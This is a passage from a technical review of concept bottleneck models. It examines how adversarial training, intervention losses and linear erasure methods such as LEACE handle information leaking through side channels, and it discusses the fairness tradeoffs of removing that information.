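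A third option goes further in the wrong direction by training the network on the adversary's loss with the labels swapped, which explicitly rewards wrong answers. Ganin and Lempitsky expected this to give stronger gradients early in training but saw no significant improvement.

The uniform target has the practical advantage that the network can learn from examples without concept labels, because computing the entropy of a prediction doesn't require knowing the right answer. The adversary still needs labelled examples.

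A uniform target fits rare concepts less well. If a concept is present in 10% of texts, a well-trained adversary with no information about it gives it a probability of 0.1 every time, not 0.5. Roy and Boddeti prove that the best network makes the adversary's predictions uniform when the attribute is independent of the task, but this can hold only if all values are equally common. The base rate is a better target for rare concepts. For the best adversary, the average of D_KL( p(c | z) ‖ p(c) ) equals I(C; Z), so driving it to zero is the same as removing the information. The choice of target would matter for a concept list as long as Steerling-8B's, where most concepts are absent from most passages.

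*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) still uses the uniform target to separate ordinary attributes into different parts of a representation. For private attributes, it suggests that high entropy is not enough and compares each example with its nearest neighbours instead.

### The Concept Bottleneck LLM

Sun and colleagues applied these ideas to a language model. Their design has two modules, which train at the same time.

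The first module is the language model. Llama 3 turns the text so far into an internal vector, which goes to two layers in parallel. The concept layer produces one value per concept and sets negative values to zero, because it is unclear whether a negative value for "sport" would mean the absence of sport or something opposed to it. The second layer, which is unsupervised, is the side channel. A final linear layer takes the outputs of both layers and scores every token in the vocabulary.

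The second module is the adversary, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the side channel alone. It is needed only during training.

The total loss has five terms:

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

| Term | What it measures | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| L_c, concept loss | Cross-entropy between the concept units and the true concept | Llama 3 and the concept layer |
| L_t, token loss | Cross-entropy of the next token | Llama 3, both parallel layers and the final layer |
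| L_e, negative entropy loss | How confident the adversary's prediction is | The side channel and Llama 3 below it |
| L_d, detection loss | Cross-entropy of the adversary's prediction | The adversary only |
| R(W), weight penalty | Size of the weights W from concept units to tokens | Those weights |

The negative entropy loss is Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the adversary's probability for concept k. This is Roy and Boddeti's uniform-target loss without the constant log m. With four news topics, it is 0 when the adversary gives one topic 100% and −1.39 nats when it gives each topic 25%. Confusing the adversary can therefore lower the network's loss by at most 1.39 nats. Gradient reversal has no such limit, because the adversary's cross-entropy grows without bound as its probability for the correct topic approaches zero.

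Sun and colleagues use adversarial training but not literal gradient reversal, because no layer flips a gradient. In an appendix, Ganin and Lempitsky describe a general scheme with separate losses for the adversary and the network. Gradient reversal is the special case where the network's loss is −λ times the adversary's. In Sun and colleagues' method, these losses are L_d for the adversary and L_e for the network.

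Because of the restrictions in the table's last column, a program can't just add up the five terms and let every gradient reach every parameter. If L_e could also change the adversary, training could set the adversary's weights to zero so that it gave every concept the same probability, which would satisfy the loss without removing anything from the side channel. If L_d could change the side channel, training would make the concepts easier to read from it.

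The adversary also counteracts a side effect of the weight penalty R(W), which pushes the final layer toward using copies of concepts in the side channel. With those copies removed, the final layer can use the topic only by incurring the penalty.

Sun and colleagues used the categories that came with four text datasets as concept labels, such as the four news topics or positive and negative reviews. The adversary changed how accurately the concept units recognised these categories by less than half a percentage point on every dataset, and steering worked better with it on all four.

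Their choice of a linear adversary weakens the argument that a learned opponent finds what a fixed penalty misses. Suppose a linear adversary ignores the side channel and always reports the concept's base rate π. The gradient of its loss with respect to its weights is then

E[(π − c) z] = −Cov(c, z)

If the side channel is uncorrelated with the concept, this gradient is zero. This kind of linear classifier's loss has no false minima, so the classifier can do no better than predict the base rate. A linear adversary therefore detects a dependence exactly when a covariance penalty would. In the four-species example with side-channel values 2, −2, 1 and −1, the adversary's loss stays at 1 bit, as it would if the side channel contained no information about the wings.

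The adversary still has one advantage over the penalty, because shrinking the side channel's values doesn't help the network against it. If every value halves, a linear adversary can double its weights and predict as well as before.

The adversary needs at least one hidden layer to detect more than correlation. In the same example, such an adversary could compute the value's magnitude and infer the wing colour from it. Ganin and Lempitsky used adversaries with one or two hidden layers. They called the choice of architecture somewhat arbitrary and thought tuning it might improve their results.

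### A critic on the concept values

An adversary can also read the concept values, where the aim is to remove task leakage. *Tackling Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a project without a side channel, trains a second classifier, the critic, to predict the *label* from the predicted concepts. The concept encoder and the label predictor minimise

L_task + λ_c L_concept − λ_adv L_critic

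while the critic minimises L_critic. The idea is that leakage lets a classifier do better with predicted concepts than with true ones. The critic plays the part of a classifier that exploits this, and the encoder learns to remove its advantage.

The trouble is that the critic and the label predictor are the same kind of classifier, with the same input, the same target and the same loss. Suppose both are as good as possible for the current encoder. They must then have equal losses, so L_critic = L_task and the objective becomes

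λ_c L_concept + (1 − λ_adv) L_task

This is ordinary joint training with a smaller weight on the task. With λ_c = 1 and λ_adv = 0.9, it has the same solution as joint training with a concept weight of 10. At λ_adv = 1, the task has no influence on the encoder, as in sequential training. Above 1, training pushes the encoder to make its concept values *less* useful for the task, and only the concept loss prevents this.

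The critic therefore can't separate leaked information from legitimate information. The training penalizes the encoder just as much when the critic uses black wings to help identify a species, which is legitimate, as when it uses the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, which is leakage.

The project reports that leakage fell almost to zero and accuracy stayed competitive, but it gives no figures. Some reduction would be plausible even if the critic had no special effect. Parisini and colleagues found that a larger concept weight reduces leakage up to a point, and adding the critic late in training, as the project did, would act like raising that weight in a second stage. This would also explain why leakage between concepts fell, which surprised the project's author. A critic that lags behind the label predictor could have other effects, but a fair test would have to compare it with a plain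 model trained at the matching concept weight.

The project's simplified version of the objective adds some confusion by giving the critic a weight of 1 − λ_adv instead of λ_adv, so a larger λ_adv means a weaker critic.

The idea could work if the critic received the true concepts as well as the predicted ones. Its lowest possible loss would then be H(Y | Ĉ, C). The encoder could raise this to at most H(Y | C), and reaching that maximum would remove I(Y; Ĉ | C), the added information that Makonnen and colleagues measure. The encoder would no longer be penalized for legitimate concept information, since the critic would already have it.

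### An adversary on the output

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) put the adversary at the end of the model. The model's task was to name the action in a photograph of a person, such as frying or pedalling. The dataset had 20,792 images in 200 categories. The concepts were 1,976 phrases from a language model, and CLIP scored how well each phrase matched each image. A sparse linear layer predicted the action from these scores, and the adversary tried to infer the person's gender from that prediction.

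They measured bias amplification by comparing how accurately gender can be guessed from the model's predicted actions and from the true actions, after adding enough random errors to the true actions to match the model's performance. If the guess from the predicted actions is more accurate, the model has added a gender association that the data and random errors don't explain.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias amplification before | Bias amplification after |
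|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| Sparse concept model | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
| Concept model with a top-k filter | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

The top-k filter, which doesn't need gender labels, keeps only an image's k highest concept scores and sets the rest to zero. This removes many of the small values that can carry hidden information.

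Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias, from 8.68% in the untreated network without concepts to 6.29% in their best model, which has both the filter and the adversary. The adversary accounts for only part of that reduction. It cut bias amplification by 20% in the filtered model, 16% in the sparse one and 17% in the network without concepts, so it worked about as well without a concept layer as with one.

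A failed attempt to remove gender by hand also supports using an adversary. The researchers asked a language model to rate the concepts for gender bias, deleted the 46 most biased and retrained the linear layer. The model became no fairer, and they suggest that the retrained layer recovered gender from the remaining concepts. When they trained a model to predict gender from the concept scores, its strongest clues for men included "a necktie", but also "clay" and "a mat", which have no obvious connection to gender. Setting the scores of biased concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, did lower bias amplification, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

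An adversary removes the need to choose which concepts to delete, because it responds to gender information in the output regardless of which concepts that information came from. But this adversary changed only the linear layer, so anyone who trains a new linear layer on the unchanged concept scores without an adversary can bring the gender information back.

An adversary on the output also faces a conflict that one on a side channel can avoid. In these photographs, some actions are more common among men and others among women, so an accurate prediction of the action necessarily reveals some information about gender. Roy and Boddeti point out that when the attribute and the task are related, the network can't fully hide the attribute and also predict the task as well as possible, and λ sets the trade-off. Information removed from the output is lost from the prediction, but a network can remove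 a concept from a side channel and still use it, because the concept unit supplies it.

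## The case for accepting some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because most concept sets are incomplete. If "scales" is not among the concepts, for example, a model without leakage will be less accurate at recognising reptiles. Researchers who use fixed constraints or adversaries instead treat leakage as a defect.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft-concept models on the bird photographs with different numbers of attributes. Missing attributes reduced accuracy most in independently trained models, which leak the least. With 22 attributes, an independent model reached 47.6%. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) had earlier cut the list from 112 attributes to 22 for models that leak more. The accuracy of a jointly trained model fell from 71.0% to 56.5%. A concept embedding model, which gives each concept a learned vector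 instead of a number, fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%.

Few researchers would dispute this part of the argument. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel to their hard model for the same reason. But Espinosa Zarlenga also assumes that losing accuracy is worse than losing some interpretability, and cites user studies that support this. Someone who must justify every decision may consider the loss of interpretability worse.

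Espinosa Zarlenga also considers the evidence against leakage inconclusive. Papers that call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define interpretability in a measurable way, so nobody can test the claim. When the concepts are incomplete, a partial explanation in terms of named concepts is still useful. This argument slightly undervalues strict models. A model without leakage may be wrong more often, but a person can trace every one of its answers to its concept values, which isn't possible with a leaky model.

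### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Both assume that the model's representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. In a model with a side channel, the concept units are the parts C̄ᵢ, and the side channel is a remainder R that all the concepts share.

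Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency means that the remainder holds all the label information that is in the photograph but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that each concept unit adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the corresponding true concept adds to the other true concepts.

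In the four-species example, with wing colour as the only named concept, both amounts should be 1 bit:

| Side channel carries | Label information it adds to the true wing colour | Label information the wing unit adds to it | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | No, not sufficient |
| Tail pattern | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| Full species | 1 bit | 0 bits | No, not localised |

Under the definition, leakage inside a single concept value, such as the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, is not benign, because an intervention erases it. Leakage can be benign only if the extra information is stored separately from the concept value, so that it survives the intervention.

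### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to the joint training objective. For each training photograph, the model makes a second prediction with every concept set to its true value c, while the side channel keeps the values it computed from the photograph. The intervention loss is the task loss of that second prediction:

L_int = E[ L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

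In a model with no side channel, this is the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor.

Minimising the intervention loss maximises sufficiency. With the best possible label predictor, the loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the loss can fall only if the remainder adds more label information to the true concepts.

However, the loss doesn't directly reward localisation. In the four-species example, a side channel that carries the full species also brings the loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks localise concepts anyway because training favours simple solutions. If the wing unit already supplies the true wing colour, using it is simpler than learning to encode wing colour again elsewhere.

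This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, chose 22 neurons near its output and overwrote them with true attributes to compute the intervention loss. After training, those neurons predicted their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81 when they were not overwritten, although no loss had directly trained them to.

The main test used 22 bird attributes and a side channel of 500 units. Without the intervention loss, correcting concepts did not improve the side-channel model's accuracy. With the loss, corrections helped. Before any correction, the model trained with the loss was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. These two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

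Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that the two label predictors gave each species. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the intervention loss, the model with the side channel shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

The weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because a concept copied across hundreds of side-channel units can have a large total weight there without any single unit reaching the top five. The interventions used only true values, and the results of Zabounidis and colleagues show that such interventions can't rule out these copies.

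The intervention loss also helped on other datasets, with two qualifications. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, soft models without a side channel started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as users corrected concepts, because the corrections overwrote the leaked information. On a dataset of 717 scene types with about 20 photographs each, Espinosa Zarlenga also tested models that randomly dropped 75% of side-channel units during training, to keep them from memorising the photographs.

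The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* randomly drops its whole side channel during training. The side channel mainly helps with classes that the concepts can't predict, which is its proper role when the concepts are insufficient for the task.

### When a true correction does harm

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful interventions, because a label predictor may ignore the concept units. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, reported a more serious problem in an October 2026 follow-up, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They define intervention harm as the increase in average task loss when someone replaces predicted concepts with true ones, and prove that it can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

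Their proof constructs a small example, which bird attributes can illustrate. A bird scores 1 point for black wings (C) and b points for a striped tail (U), and the model must predict the total. Black wings are the only named concept, and the encoder gets them wrong with probability p. The side channel is a single bit that is 1 when the *predicted* wing value differs from the tail value:

Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

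The label predictor recovers the tail by combining the wing unit with this bit.

Suppose b is 10 and a bird has black wings and a plain tail, so its true score is 1. The encoder misses the black wings and sets the wing unit to 0. The tail value is also 0, so the side channel is 0, which means "same value as the wings". The label predictor correctly decodes a plain tail and predicts a score of 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the wing unit to 1, the side channel stays at 0, so the label predictor decodes a striped tail and predicts 11, which is off by 10.

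Correction raises the average squared error over all birds from p to b²p, or from 0.01 to 100 when p = 0.01 and b = 100. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits, the entropy of the encoder's mistakes. Localisation holds exactly, because the wing unit gives 1 bit about the score beyond what the side channel reveals, and the true wing colour alone also gives 1 bit.

The harm is unlimited only because squared error grows with b. The model predicts the wrong score equally often before and after the correction, so its accuracy doesn't change. The example shows that two conditions on the representation are not enough, because they don't constrain how the label predictor responds when a concept value changes but the side channel stays the same. It doesn't count against the intervention loss, which would be high for this model and zero if the side channel recorded the tail directly.

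### Correcting only some concepts

The intervention loss covers only full interventions, in which someone corrects every concept. Most interventions in practice are partial, since a birdwatcher facing dozens of attributes will check only a few. Verghese and colleagues point out that the loss does not directly constrain these intermediate states, where some concept values are true and others are still wrong.

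They propose that correcting one more concept should never increase the average task loss. If that holds for every concept and every set of earlier corrections, no sequence of corrections can do harm. Their monotonic loss penalises violations:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ]

Here ℓ_S is the task loss on an example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Fifty concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets S, so the method samples five correction steps for each batch. It also stops the penalty from changing the concept predictions, since the model might otherwise reduce it by predicting concepts less accurately.

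The first test used synthetic data with only five named concepts, so all 120 correction orders could be tried. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of orders passed through a harmful state. Full corrections did more harm when the label depended more on unnamed concepts. The intervention loss made full corrections helpful on average, but partial ones could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

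For the bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes. They trained three models on each set, all with a 32-unit side channel, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting every attribute raised the task loss by an average of 0.0198 nats in models with neither loss and lowered it by 0.0019 in models with the intervention loss. But even with the intervention loss, 91.2% of orders passed through a state worse than no correction.

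Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. The average largest increase in task loss during correction fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with the intervention loss and 78.1% with both.

Partial harm was therefore common but small. Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if any intermediate state raises the loss by more than 10⁻⁸. An increase of 0.0054 nats lowers the typical probability given to the correct species by about half a per cent of its value. But this loss is an average over all test birds, so the harm to individual predictions could be much larger. The intervention loss also raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156. With both losses, the error was 0.146.

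### Leakage poisoning

Verghese and colleagues suspect that partial corrections do harm by creating combinations of concept and side-channel values that were absent from training. Unfamiliar images can cause a similar problem, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. Suppose a photograph is noisy but a birdwatcher can still make out the bird's attributes. The birdwatcher can replace the encoder's mistakes with familiar concept values, but the side channel still contains whatever the network computed from the noisy pixels. This can still make the predicted label wrong, even after the birdwatcher has corrected every concept.

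They tested this by changing up to 10% of the colour values in each bird photograph to their minimum or maximum. The table shows species accuracy before and after correcting all 112 attributes. The post-hoc models derive their concepts from a network already trained to classify species.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Noisy, before | Noisy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, soft concepts | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
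| Post-hoc, no side channel | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc, with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

If a model has no side channel, correcting every concept makes the noise irrelevant, because the output then depends only on the corrected concepts. After correction, the post-hoc model with a side channel gained about 5 points on clean photographs but lost more than 33 on noisy ones.

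Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for interventions. Whatever the images look like, a model's accuracy after a correction should be at least that of the best classifier that knows only the corrected concept values. Their own model, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed vector c̄ᵢ plus an image-dependent vector rᵢ(x), which carries the leakage:

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

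H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability for the concept. If the encoder predicts a probability of 0.5, the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.9 about half of it remains, and at 0.99 about 92%. Noisy images should make the encoder less certain, which would reduce the leakage when the leakage is likely to mislead.

MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model on clean bird photographs, with either 112 or 22 attributes. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate after full correction. It usually met the minimum standard, though not on CIFAR-10. However, experts can't correct a concept they can't recognise in a damaged image, and most of the leakage remains when the encoder makes confident predictions about an unfamiliar image.

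In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such safety concerns are legitimate but sets them aside as general problems of neural networks. The post-hoc results are a reason to keep them in the debate about leakage, because whether a model recovered from noise depended on the side channel.

### Localisation and independence compared

An adversary trains the side channel Z to be independent of the concepts, so that I(C; Z) = 0. Localisation requires each concept's influence on the label to sit in its own unit. For a single concept that the encoder always predicts correctly, an identity connects the two:

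I(Y; C | Z) − I(Y; C) = I(C; Z | Y) − I(C; Z)

Localisation holds when the left side is zero. If the species determines the concept, as in the cleaned bird data, I(C; Z | Y) is also zero, so localisation requires the same independence as an adversary does. For example, if breast colour is the named concept, a side channel that carries the correlated colour of the underparts violates both conditions.

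The conditions differ when a concept is irrelevant to the label. Suppose "perched on a branch" is a named concept that is equally common in every species. A side channel that copies it satisfies localisation, because the concept unit had no label information to add. An adversary would remove the copy, even though the copy doesn't harm species predictions.

They also differ when named concepts are redundant. If "black wings" and "dark wings" apply to exactly the same birds, neither adds information once the other is known. Both sides of the localisation formula are then zero, even if the side channel copies both concepts and the label predictor ignores their units. An adversary could detect these copies. This may be a serious gap in the definition for the bird data, where the attributes come in groups of mutually exclusive options and an attribute's value can often be inferred from the others.

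An independent side channel can also fail localisation. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of black wings and a striped tail is present, and the side channel encodes whether the tail is striped. Wing colour alone provides no information about the label, but it provides a full bit once the tail is known. The formula requires these two amounts to be equal, so this side channel fails localisation even though it would pass an adversarial test.

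Making the side channel independent of the concepts sometimes lowers accuracy unnecessarily. Debot and Marra give the example of a model whose side channel chooses which logical rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts are complete, they contain all the information useful for choosing a rule, so removing that information from the side channel would make the choice random. They also note that independence doesn't stop a model from relying heavily on its side channel for everything the concepts leave out.

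The two approaches differ more in training than their formulas suggest, because Espinosa Zarlenga's method doesn't optimise localisation directly. The intervention loss lets the side channel record the colour of a bird's underparts, while an adversary pushes the network to record only whether that colour matches the breast. If the network compares it with the *predicted* breast colour, this signal has the same flaw as the side channel in Verghese and colleagues' proof.

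Their side channel is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the true wing colour, so even the best possible adversary would perform at chance and leave the channel unchanged. The intervention loss would penalise the channel. The model of Marcou and colleagues is another possible remedy, because correcting a concept also updates the side channel.

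## Does the adversary erase concept information or hide it?

When an adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the side channel may no longer contain information about the concept, or may contain it in a form the adversary can't decode. Researchers can often tell which by freezing the network and training a new classifier, called a probe, on its representations.

### Fresh probes after adversarial training

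Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. A small recurrent network encoded each tweet, and a classifier predicted the tweet's label, which was either its sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer, trained through gradient reversal, predicted the author's race, gender or age from the encoding. The data were balanced, so guessing would score 50% and the label gave no information about the attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe on the same tweets, using the same architecture as the adversary.

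| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in all four cases. Probes also did better than chance on held-out parts of the training data, scoring 58.1% to 64.3%, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. On tweets that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, the probe for race in the sentiment model reached 59.7%.

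The adversary still removed some information. If a probe's errors are equally common in both directions, the information its answers carry about race fell by five-sixths, from 0.062 bits at 64.5% accuracy to 0.010 bits at 56.0%. The information about gender fell only from 0.030 to 0.021 bits.

These averages understate the leakage for some tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times, with a new probe each time. On 946 of the 10,000 development tweets, at least nine of the ten probes agreed, and their shared answer was right for 776 of them, or 82%. These tweets used rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. Leakage may be higher for these tweets because the adversary had too few chances to act on rare words associated with one group.

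Stronger adversaries helped, but not consistently. Elazar and Goldberg widened the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave the adversary more weight, or trained several at once. No setting was best in every case, and none removed the attributes completely. Training with five adversaries cut the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment model and 54.1% for gender. But with a 2,000-unit adversary, the probe recovered race with 58.1% accuracy, which was higher than with the original adversary. The probe's lowest accuracy for age, 53.2%, came from a heavily weighted adversary that also cut task accuracy from 72.5% to 69.0%.

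### A concept encoded in a product

A small example shows how a side channel can defeat an adversary completely. Let s be +1 for black wings and −1 for red ones. The side channel has two units, one holding a random sign r and the other the product r·s. The four cases are equally common:

| Wings (s) | First unit (r) | Second unit (r·s) | Size of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | +1 | +1 | 2 |
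| Black (+1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Red (−1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Red (−1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A logistic classifier computes the score w₁r + w₂(r·s) + b and turns it into a probability. Both units average zero among black-winged birds and among red-winged birds, so neither is correlated with wing colour. As shown earlier, a linear adversary can't detect a concept in uncorrelated units, so its best output is 50% for every bird, with a loss of 1 bit.

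Yet the two units together determine wing colour exactly, since r × (r·s) = s. A network with two hidden units can compute it:

s = ReLU(r + r·s) + ReLU(−r − r·s) − 1

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the first two terms add up to the size of the sum in the table.

An adversary with a hidden layer could learn this rule, but longer products need more complex rules. If three units hold r₁, r₂ and r₁r₂s, no two of them reveal anything about s. With k units built the same way, any k − 1 of them reveal nothing about s.

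Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe the extreme case of a representation that contains the concept in encrypted form. All the information is there, but no practical classifier could extract it. They conjecture that protecting a concept from every nonlinear classifier requires either damaging the rest of the representation or knowing in detail how the data arose.

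Concept information hidden in the side channel of a concept bottleneck model does harm only if something can decode it. The label predictor can learn to decode it even when the adversary can't, because the label predictor trains together with the side channel. The adversary therefore needs to be at least as good as the label predictor at extracting the concept.

### What a linear adversary protects

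The language model of Sun and colleagues seems to meet this requirement, because its adversary and final layer are both linear. If the best linear adversary cannot beat the base rate, the side channel has the same average value for every topic. It then adds the same average amount to a token's score in sport articles as in business articles.

However, the model passes all the scores together through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. This step is not linear, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that it can recover a concept that no linear classifier could predict. The paper rejects the earlier argument that a language model's output layer is safe because it is linear.

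Their example has the same four-corner layout as the table. Suppose s is now +1 for sport and −1 for business, and the final layer gives four tokens these weights on the two side-channel units:

| Token | Weights | Score for sport, r = +1 | Score for sport, r = −1 | Score for business, r = +1 | Score for business, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | (3, 3) | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| "team" | (−3, −3) | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
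| "shares" | (3, −3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| "profit" | (−3, 3) | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Every token has an average score of zero for both topics, but in each case one token gets a probability of 99.5%, and that token always fits the topic. This information comes entirely from the side channel, so changing the sport unit would not remove it.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a choice between only two labels can't reveal the concept in this way. Their proof uses classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on whether the score passes a threshold, and assumes that these classifiers fail too, which training against a logistic adversary doesn't guarantee. In the wing example, the rule "black if r + r·s is greater than 1" is right in three of the four cases, even though the best logistic classifier always outputs 50%. Using this rule to choose between two tokens would reveal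 0.31 bits about the wings.

They tested the idea on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model from Google. After removing gender with a linear method, they trained classifiers to sort the biographies into whatever labels would best reveal gender. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. This shows only what a linear output layer could do, because the labels were chosen to reveal gender. Predictions from classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less.

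Topic information does help a model predict the next token, and the model's vocabulary has far more than eight tokens. It is unknown whether Sun and colleagues' model uses its side channel in this way. Their appendix repeats the main tests with Llama 2 and Mistral models, but they report no probe of the side channel.

### Linear erasure with a guarantee

If the aim is only to defeat linear classifiers, an adversary isn't necessary. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can't improve on the base rate exactly when the representation has the same mean for every value of the concept, or equivalently when its covariance with the concept is zero. Their method, LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation:

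r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The method subtracts the mean μ from x and whitens the result with the matrix W. The projection P then keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the method subtracts this part from the original x.

For example, suppose wing colour s and tail pattern t are independent signs (±1), and a side channel holds s + t in one unit and t in the other. Setting the first unit to zero would remove the wing colour, but it would also discard that unit's information about the tail. LEACE uses the second unit to separate s from t in the first, and turns (s + t, t) into (t, t). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the unit to zero.

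*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) had earlier treated the problem as a game, called R-LACE. A linear predictor with weights θ tries to recover the concept y, while a projection P deletes k directions to stop it:

min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

R-LACE alternates between several updates to the predictor and several to the projection. This game is hard to optimise because the set of allowed projections isn't convex. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains that R-LACE searches the smallest convex set containing them and converts the result back into a true projection at the end. On BERT representations of biographies, R-LACE removed nearly all linearly available gender information with a small change to the representations. LEACE removed all of it about a hundred times faster.

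An even older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions the classifier uses. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still left some linear information.

The guarantee has limits even against linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank people by group when the group means are equal. Suppose one group scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, while the other always scores 0. Both groups average zero, but a member of the first scores higher than a member of the second 75% of the time. The paper also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each task label. If a unit holds y·s, where y is +1 for one profession and −1 for another and s is gender, it may have no overall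 correlation with gender but still equal s among people in the first profession.

The gender experiment in *LEACE* may show this effect. After erasure, the existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. A new linear classifier trained on the erased representations reached 78.1% accuracy, but its gap was 0.158, so most of the fairness gain was lost.

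LEACE leaves the sign-product side channel unchanged because the channel's covariance with wing colour is already zero. A fixed representation is unlikely to have such an encoding by accident, and LEACE and R-LACE can't create one because they only apply a linear edit. An encoder trained against a linear constraint isn't limited to linear edits, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training would get around the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

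### When the concept and the task are correlated

Complete erasure can also make some prediction errors unavoidable. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that if a yes-or-no prediction is independent of a binary attribute, its error rates in the attribute's two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of "yes".

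Suppose a model must predict whether a bird lives in woodland, which is true of 80% of black-winged birds and 20% of red-winged ones. If its predictions are independent of wing colour, the model must predict "yes" at the same rate q for both groups. Its error rate is then at least |0.8 − q| for black-winged birds and |0.2 − q| for red-winged ones, and these add up to at least 0.6. If the groups are equally large, the model is wrong at least 30% of the time, however clearly the photograph shows the answer. If independence is only partial, so that the rates of "yes" may differ by 0.2, the minimum sum falls to 0.4.

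This limit applies fully to an adversary on the output. For an adversary on the side channel, it applies only to what the model predicts from that channel alone, because the model still gets wing colour from the wing unit.

Correlation also makes adversaries and probes less reliable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study a representation with separate features for the task and the concept, where the concept features alone can predict the concept perfectly. They prove that a linear probe for the concept will still use the task features if doing so separates the hardest examples by a wider margin. Deleting the probe's direction then damages task information, and repeated deletion can reduce the task classifier to guessing.

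They also construct an example in which adversarial training fails. The network must compress a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. It can use profession alone or a mixture of the two, and either way the gender adversary has 50% accuracy and the profession classifier has 100%. The mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training leads to the mixture, and the final classifier uses gender even though the adversary does no better than chance. In their experiments on language inference, tweets and synthetic data, adversarial training never removed all the concept features. On most datasets, it left about as many as ordinary training did.

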